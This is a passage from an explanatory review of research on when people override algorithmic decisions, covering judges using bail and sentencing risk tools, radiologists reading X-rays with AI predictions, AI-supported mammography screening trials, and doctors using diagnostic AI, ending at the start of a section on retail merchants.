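Elections can also change judges' incentives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant against a recommendation may be especially easy to blame, so scrutiny can reduce overrides without making decisions more accurate.

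Judges who follow a bail recommendation to avoid blame may ignore useful information that the algorithm lacks. A low override rate therefore does not prove that judges trust the algorithm or have nothing to add.

### Overrides in sentencing and parole

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing across the state in 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from its recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other aims.

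Judges seem to have aimed partly for leniency towards young people. In a 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending. Reoffending rates alone may not capture what these judges wanted to achieve, since a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 35-year-old for the same crime.

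The tool still led to harsher sentences for young defendants. According to The Washington Informer, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after Virginia adopted it, and their sentences became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants. These increases would probably have been larger if judges had not overridden the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so a study of only the first few months could have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

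In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released from prison in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended a level of supervision, which parole officers could change. Using the random assignment of officers to parolees, Assamidanov and Powell found that reoffending fell when officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, but did not change significantly when they chose lighter supervision.

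Closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for almost anyone, so the reduction doesn't show that officers were good at spotting high-risk people. The lenient overrides may be more informative, since they saved staff time with no clear increase in crime. Powell works for the department that supervised the parolees.

### Race and judges' overrides

The PSA does not include race, but a judge usually knows a defendant's race and may consider it when deciding whether to override. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's recommendation were more likely to be non-white than those released in line with it. The detained defendants also had more prior arrests and convictions, so the racial difference alone doesn't show discrimination.

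Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have had. Judges who made more accurate decisions also tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in this court.

After a judge handled a case involving a shocking crime, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points. The rate for white defendants fell by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The ability to override the algorithm therefore let judges introduce a racial difference that had nothing to do with the defendants in front of them.

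In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences in bail decisions. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have produced significantly more errors for non-white defendants than the judge made without it. The result for white defendants was unclear.

The evidence from Virginia is mixed. The Washington Informer reported that Black defendants received longer sentences after the state adopted its tool. *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a Bacon's Rebellion blog post about the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, reports that racial disparities did not increase statewide. Among the judges who used the scores most, however, sentences rose in relative terms, apparently for Black defendants. If so, judges who often departed from the scores may have prevented some disparity.

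## Radiologists who are shown AI predictions

Researchers who study bail can only infer what information a judge had that the algorithm lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues controlled this directly in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, varying whether a radiologist reading a chest X-ray saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The X-rays came from past cases, so the radiologists' answers didn't affect anyone's care.

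### How the experiment worked

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The X-rays came from 324 patients in Stanford University's health system.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image-recognition model trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition based on the image alone. Only the radiologists could therefore use the patient's history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a white patch on an X-ray is probably pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has not.

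The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 with each combination of AI and history, and never saw the same patient twice.
- The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays with all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

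The radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had each condition. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for any condition they had not ruled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then needed to know the correct diagnosis for each patient. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect are ill, which creates a selective labels problem. So the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to assess every patient from the X-ray and history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. This gave them a diagnosis for every case, but accuracy in the study therefore means agreement with experts, who can be wrong.

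### History helped and the AI did not

The main results cover two broad categories, white patches in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates reached 0.88, so those estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

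When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the predictions but didn't become more accurate on average. The average error was 22.6 percentage points when they saw neither the predictions nor the patient's history. Showing them the predictions raised the error by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, and they took about 4% longer. Showing them the history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%.

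Some of these results depend on how the researchers defined the correct diagnosis. When they used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the specialists', the AI did better than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. Across the alternative definitions, the effect of showing radiologists the AI's predictions ranged from 0.6 points less error to 1.9 points more. When the researchers left out cases on which the specialists' verdict was unclear, the benefit of seeing the patient's history was also smaller and could have been due to chance. The specialists had seen the history too, which may have made it easier for radiologists who saw it to agree with them.

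The AI's average effect on accuracy was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to 0%, and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. Accuracy also rose when radiologists had been unsure on their own, and fell when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Someone who used the predictions correctly would not have done worse in any of these groups, because they could have ignored predictions that added no information.

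### Combining two opinions with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a radiologist's opinion with an AI prediction. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 20% probability is 1 to 4. The radiologist multiplies these odds by the prediction's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the condition as to patients without it. The ratio has to be calculated among patients who look the same to the radiologist. Otherwise, the radiologist counts some evidence twice.

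Agarwal and colleagues allow for mistakes by adding two weights:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without the AI)

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses the correct likelihood ratio. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is a form of algorithm aversion. The other error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray.

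Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4, after allowing for what the radiologist has seen. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance. A radiologist who gives the prediction too little weight, say a quarter of the weight it deserves, multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 (the fourth root of 4) and arrives at 26%.

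The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a missed condition as about twice as bad as a false alarm, so follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above one in three. The radiologist in the example should therefore recommend follow-up, but does not. Among 100 such patients, that decision misses 50 who have the condition and spares 50 who don't from unnecessary follow-up. However, the radiologist would have made the same decision without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight never does worse with it than without it.

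**Ignoring the overlap.** Suppose 15% of all patients have the condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow on 200 patients' X-rays. Of these, 50 have the condition, so the radiologist correctly puts each patient's chance at 25%. The AI predicts a chance of about 30% for 120 patients, 90 of whom have a faint shadow.

| Patients for whom the AI predicts about 30% | Number | Have the condition |
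|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist sees a faint shadow** | 90 | 15 (17%) |
| **Radiologist sees clear signs** | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| **Total** | 120 | 36 (30%) |

The AI's prediction is right on average, since 30% of these 120 patients have the condition. But it should lower the radiologist's estimate for a patient with a faint shadow from 25% to 17%, because the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is a sign of the condition.

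A radiologist who ignores the overlap sees only that 30% is twice the usual rate of 15%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which raises the estimate from 25% to 45%. The radiologist now recommends follow-up for all 90 patients, and 75 of these recommendations are false alarms. Without the AI, the radiologist would have missed 15 cases, which is as harmful as 30 false alarms, so seeing the AI's prediction more than doubles the harm.

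The two errors can partly cancel out. If the radiologist ignores the overlap but gives the AI only a quarter of the proper weight, the estimate rises to 29%, which is still a move in the wrong direction but not enough to change the decision. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap, would lead to the 75 false alarms.

### Evidence for the two errors

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the two versions of the experiment in which the same radiologist assessed each patient with and without the AI. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions, then used it to calculate how much each radiologist should have changed their estimates in response to the AI. This calculation assumes that the unaided estimates capture all the information in the X-ray that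 both the radiologist and the AI used.

In the best-fitting model, radiologists made both errors, putting a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own opinion. The model also explained why radiologists, on average, raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted cases by what ignoring the overlap should do:

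- In 25% of cases, it should move the radiologist in the right direction without going too far. The AI reduced the error by 9.5 points in these cases.
- In 52%, it should move the radiologist in the right direction but possibly too far. The AI raised the error by 3.2 points.
- In 23%, it should move the radiologist in the wrong direction. The AI raised the error by 4.2 points.

Weighted by how common they are, these effects add up to almost nothing, which matches the overall result.

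The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they give the AI too little weight. In one check, the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for over- and underconfidence. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fit best, but the weights were now nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion.

Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for missing something, so they let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues reject this because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to 0%.

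### Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists

Since showing everyone the AI's predictions didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital could divide the work instead. The AI reads each X-ray first. Depending on its prediction, the case then goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The best choice is the one with the lowest total cost:

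total cost = m × expected harm from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers expressed the harm from errors as a number of missed diagnoses, counting a false alarm as about half of one, and used the experiment to estimate that harm for each level of the AI's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the AI as free.

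Suppose a missed diagnosis costs $1,000. When the AI predicts 5%, the expected harm is $30 for the AI alone, $50 for a radiologist alone and $40 for a radiologist with the AI. When it predicts 40%, the expected harm is $300 for the AI alone, $220 for a radiologist alone and $250 for a radiologist with the AI.

| AI's prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
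| **5%** | $30 | $60 | $50 |
| **40%** | $300 | $230 | $260 |

The AI should decide the first case, and a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction should decide the second. If a missed diagnosis cost only $100, the AI would also be the cheapest choice for the second case, at $30 compared with $32 and $35 for the other two options.

For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100. If it cost much more, radiologists would be involved in up to 51% of cases, and would decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The division of cases that minimised errors would also save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient, compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

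If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, the rule would change. In the example, when the prediction is 40%, the expected harm for a radiologist with the AI might fall from 0.25 to 0.18, which would make this the cheapest option at $190. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists who followed Bayes' rule should see the AI's predictions in most cases if a missed diagnosis cost enough. Even if it cost $10,000, however, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because adding a radiologist wouldn't change the decision.

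The rule applies to one condition at a time, but a radiologist who has to open an X-ray to check the heart saves little time by leaving the lungs to the AI. It also rests on the assumption that radiologists would read the cases they receive as they did in the experiment. If they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases, they might expect more disease or change how carefully they look. Hospitals would also face legal obstacles, since most AI tools that American regulators have approved for clinical decisions assist a clinician instead of acting alone.

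A later experiment on fact-checking supports part of the rule. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that it was best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction in the remaining cases added almost no benefit, but they found no reason to hide it. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

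Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol arguing that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. One of their proposals gives some scans to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar says that AI systems can't yet do the full range of a senior trainee's work.

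### Which radiologists gained

The AI helped about 48% of the radiologists, while the others did no better or did worse with it. A hospital might therefore want to give it only to those who would benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 conditions. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Without the AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

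Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from seeing AI predictions. The group was varied enough for a fair test of these factors. *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024) lists experience ranging from 1 to 45 years, and 73 of the 136 radiologists who answered the survey had used AI tools.

Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Otherwise, a radiologist who happened to do badly on the unaided cases would look unskilled, then seem to gain from the AI when their results returned to normal. When the researchers deliberately used the same patients for both measurements, this effect made each extra point of unaided error appear to add roughly a third of a point of improvement.

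The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, it raised their error by 17 points. Yu and colleagues caution that these comparisons aren't evidence of how radiologists were thinking, partly because the AI may make its largest errors on unusual patients.

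*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin 2026), a newer analysis of all 227 radiologists, partly revises these findings. It also considers calibration, meaning how closely radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists gained 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from the AI if they were one standard deviation less accurate than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and 0.5 points more if they were one standard deviation better calibrated than equally accurate colleagues. Less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, and well-calibrated radiologists may be better at deciding when to rely on the AI because they know how often they are wrong.

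These links are fairly weak, and neither was statistically significant when Martin used a list of 140 radiologists that came with the earlier study's code. Average accuracy across the 15 conditions was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Many of these conditions are rare, so radiologists can score highly by correctly saying that they are absent.

### Unfamiliar tools, old models and live care

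Radiologists might use an AI better once they know it well. Before the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues told participants how accurate the AI was, showed them its predictions for 50 patients and tested their understanding. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. The radiologists in Vietnam used the AI in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy did not detectably change over that time. The experiment did not test the effect of months of practice, or of training on how to allow for the overlap, which the researchers say would need a different or longer experiment.

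The AI was also old and gave only a probability, without marking the suspicious area on the X-ray. A mark might have shown radiologists whether the AI had detected something they had not. The researchers collected part of the data in 2022 (Agarwal, 2022, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). Today's models are much more capable, so the experiment's figures for the AI alone don't apply to them.

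Combining a person's judgment with an AI's remains a problem even when the model is better. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that the person, the AI or the two together can be the most accurate, depending on how good the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. In its data, GPT-4o did better alone than with a person, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b was on the border between doing better alone and doing better with a person. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people also give AI recommendations too little weight when they are qualitative rather than numerical.

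Participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. Both results are evidence against another objection, that radiologists may be less careful when no patient is at risk.

In live care, radiologists change how they respond to an AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, but 12% by the second.

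The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which, because they don't have an independent diagnosis for each scan. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the hospitals began using the tool, but the number of scans also grew. The hospitals also did not randomly assign patients to scans with or without the AI, whereas the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening did.

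## AI support in breast-cancer screening and clinical diagnosis

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a practice called double reading. If they disagree or are unsure, two radiologists reassess the scan at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. For 23% of the cancers found at screening in one programme, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as negative, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations in a population based screening program*. But reading every scan twice takes a lot of time, even though nearly all scans are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

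### The MASAI workflow

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow.

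A commercial system called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the scan without marks, then turned on marks showing the areas the AI had flagged as suspicious. The AI also labelled about 1% of scans "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made the final decision in every case.

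Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

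| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Women recalled who had no cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Scan readings** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

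The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. They would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since 18% more is within the margin, AI-supported screening passed the test. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41).

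Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, improved significantly (p = 0.031). The improvement came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

The AI group had 65 more known cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Apart from chance, the likely explanation is that AI-supported screening found some cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening round or later. A few might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is known as overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in-situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial's reports did not measure overdiagnosis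 or deaths from breast cancer.

### What the trial didn't test

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support. AI was never used alone to make decisions, so the trial measures the effect of AI support and can't show whether the radiologists' final say improved or worsened the results. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still read each scan (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

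The trial also changed several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group had scores and marks to guide them, but usually no second reader. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the researchers are now running the AI on the control group's scans to separate these effects. They will compare how the two groups of radiologists read scans with similar scores.

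### When radiologists dismiss the AI's warnings

Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the AI labelled 490 scans extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues, and later Hernström and colleagues, argue that radiologists' final say is important for keeping false alarms down. Recalling all 490 women would have meant 301 more recalls. But the value of those 301 dismissals depends on how many of the women had cancer, which neither team had the follow-up data to check, so this is another case of the selective labels problem.

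ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, had the same problem. Two radiologists and an AI independently read scans from 54,991 women, and every scan that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings.

The consensus discussion was much more sceptical of the AI than of a radiologist. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what happened to scans that only one of the three readers had flagged:

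| Flagged only by | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI** | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22% of those recalled) |
| **One radiologist** | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4% of those recalled) |

If the AI's warnings had led to recalls as often as a radiologist's did, about 181 more women would have had further tests. Finding just six cancers among them would have matched the 3.4% rate for scans flagged by one radiologist. But the high cancer rate among the 86 recalled women doesn't prove that the others should have been recalled, because the radiologists may have left few cancers among the 1,800 women they dismissed. The researchers had not yet analysed interval cancers when AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covered the study in 2025.

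Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old scans from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, along with follow-up records of any cancer found over the next 39 months. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with an AI built by Google. Pairs of professional readers, 22 people in all, then settled the cases that needed a further opinion, though their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

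The pairs dismissed the AI's warning for 2,307 women who did not have cancer and 93 who did. Of those 93 cancers, 13 had originally been found at screening, 28 became interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

About 96% of the dismissals were therefore correct, but missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. The dismissals avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer missed, so they did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is less than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Radiologists sometimes accept a similar trade-off. In ScreenTrustCAD, they recalled 254 healthy women to find nine cancers among the scans one radiologist had flagged, or about 28 false alarms per cancer.

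Recalling all 93 women might not have found every cancer, because the AI sometimes marked the wrong place. The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 of the 84 cases where Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location. If further tests had found only that proportion of the 93 cancers, the dismissals would have avoided about 43 false alarms for each cancer missed.

The readers also had private information, because they could see a woman's earlier mammograms and the AI could not. About 75% of the women whose cancers the readers wrongly dismissed had earlier scans available, compared with about 50% of all women whose cases went to a pair in the AI workflow. The readers may have been reassured when a suspicious area had not changed in three years. The earlier scans may also have helped them dismiss false alarms correctly, so the scans could have been useful overall.

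The dismissals removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before the pairs reviewed the cases, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the future interval cancers, while the two original human readers had flagged 15%. After the review, the figures were 9% and 6%. The two workflows had similar final sensitivity, at 49% with the AI and 48% without it. Both sensitivities are low because the calculation includes cancers found up to 39 months later, some of which may not have been visible on the original scan.

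### When radiologists question a normal result

Radiologists can also override an AI that labels a scan normal. The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), provides evidence on both kinds of override. It covered 461,818 women whose scans 119 radiologists read between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI labelled scans "normal" when it classified them as cancer-free with high confidence. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

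Eisemann and colleagues found that screening with the AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. But radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the scans labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. They adjusted for this, but their comparison is still less reliable than a randomised trial.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

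The results were clearer for scans the AI had labelled normal. Radiologists using the AI sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 94 false alarms for each cancer found, many more than in the London study.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% more in the actual study. Its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's instead of 2.5% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. MASAI also suggests that few cancers would be missed, since radiologists found only six among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

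A radiologist who knows that the AI considers a scan normal may look at it less carefully, so these studies could understate what radiologists can find. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans labelled normal and 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor an alert. Among scans the AI considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 0.23 without it. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference may have another cause.

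The risk of leaving scans unread also depends on the AI and its cut-off. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography* (2026) examined an AI that would have ruled out 85,220 scans. Radiologists had caught 141 cancers among them, or 1.7 per 1,000, about seven times the rate in PRAIM when radiologists read without the AI. The AI would have kept scans showing 66 cancers that radiologists had missed for them to read. Even if they had found 70% of these, automation would have led to 95 more missed cancers overall.

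Some recalls depend on information that isn't in the scan. Of the 440 women in the first MASAI analysis who were recalled after a score of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A programme that left low-risk scans unread would still need someone to follow up on symptoms.

### The AI alone on the same scans

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the Google system on its own on scans from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

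Two of the five services were the London centres in the study by Warren and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between the AI alone and the AI combined with human readers. At those centres, sensitivity was 61% for the AI alone and 49% for the combined workflow. The combined workflow had a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 94.3% for the AI alone across all five services. Per 1,000 women, the AI alone would flag about two more cancers and raise about 25 more false alarms than the combined workflow.

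Neither option is better on both measures. As in the bail studies, a fairer test of who predicts better would set the AI's cut-off so that it recalled as many women as the human readers did. The comparison also counts the AI as correct whenever it flagged a scan from a woman who later had cancer. At the two London centres, where the researchers had records of each cancer's location, the AI had marked the exact spot in only 58% of the future interval cancers it flagged.

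A trial run in 2023 showed another reason to keep a person involved. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on 9,266 new scans at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had set its cut-off using scans from about 2016, and on the new scans it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they made the cut-off stricter, which lowered the AI's recall rate to 7% at one service and 10% at the other. If the AI had made the final decision, many healthy women would have been sent for further tests before anyone corrected the cut-off.

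These systems were all in use by 2023, and newer versions may perform differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a later version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%.

### Doctors using language models

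Large language models can help with a more open-ended task, diagnosing a patient from a description of the case. In a well-known early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases to diagnose with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

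The trial therefore found no clear improvement in the doctors' performance with GPT-4, and doctors using it scored much lower than GPT-4 alone. Like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, they gained little from good advice. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Written cases give doctors little chance to use private information. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down, so the doctor and the model can work from the same text. In a clinic, the doctor gathers those facts and may notice something that never reaches the model, such as a patient's hesitation before answering. Even if a model scores high and doctors score low on written cases, the model may do worse with what a busy doctor types during an appointment, and doctors' overrides might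 not be harmful with real patients.

Doctors can also trust a language model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

The review's main evidence on language models comes from these two trials. It describes the evidence on open-ended diagnosis as limited to a single trial with written cases. Its one author chose the studies by judgement and excluded preprints, so the review doesn't cover all the research.

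### Other diagnostic tools with real patients

The review has stronger evidence from real patients for AI that does narrower tasks. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 55% of patients when an AI highlighted possible growths during the colonoscopy, and in 40% without the AI. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29% and 20%. Both trials measured augmentation, but not whether fewer people later developed cancer. The extra growths found in the first trial were mostly small.

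Regular use of such a tool may weaken doctors' own skills. One study found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The decline resembles the negative skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

For some tasks, an AI can work without a specialist checking each result. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system correctly identified 87% of those with the eye disease it screened for and 91% of those without it. The study did not test whether a specialist who could overrule the system would have done better.

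Other systems have performed poorly after hospitals adopted them. Researchers independently tested one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Doctors have good reason to override a tool like that when their own examination points to a different diagnosis.

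## Merchants and pricing managers who change algorithmic decisions

Retailers can randomly block overrides more easily than courts or hospitals can, because a wrong price does little lasting harm. Studies of retailers therefore include some of the most direct evidence on how overrides affect outcomes.

### Car parts that merchants refused to drop

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied an American retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the merchants' decision about which parts to stock. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a store has room for only some of them. Customers who need a part to get their car running won't wait for it, so a store that doesn't have it loses the sale. But demand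 for any one part is so low that a store sells through its stock only about once a year.

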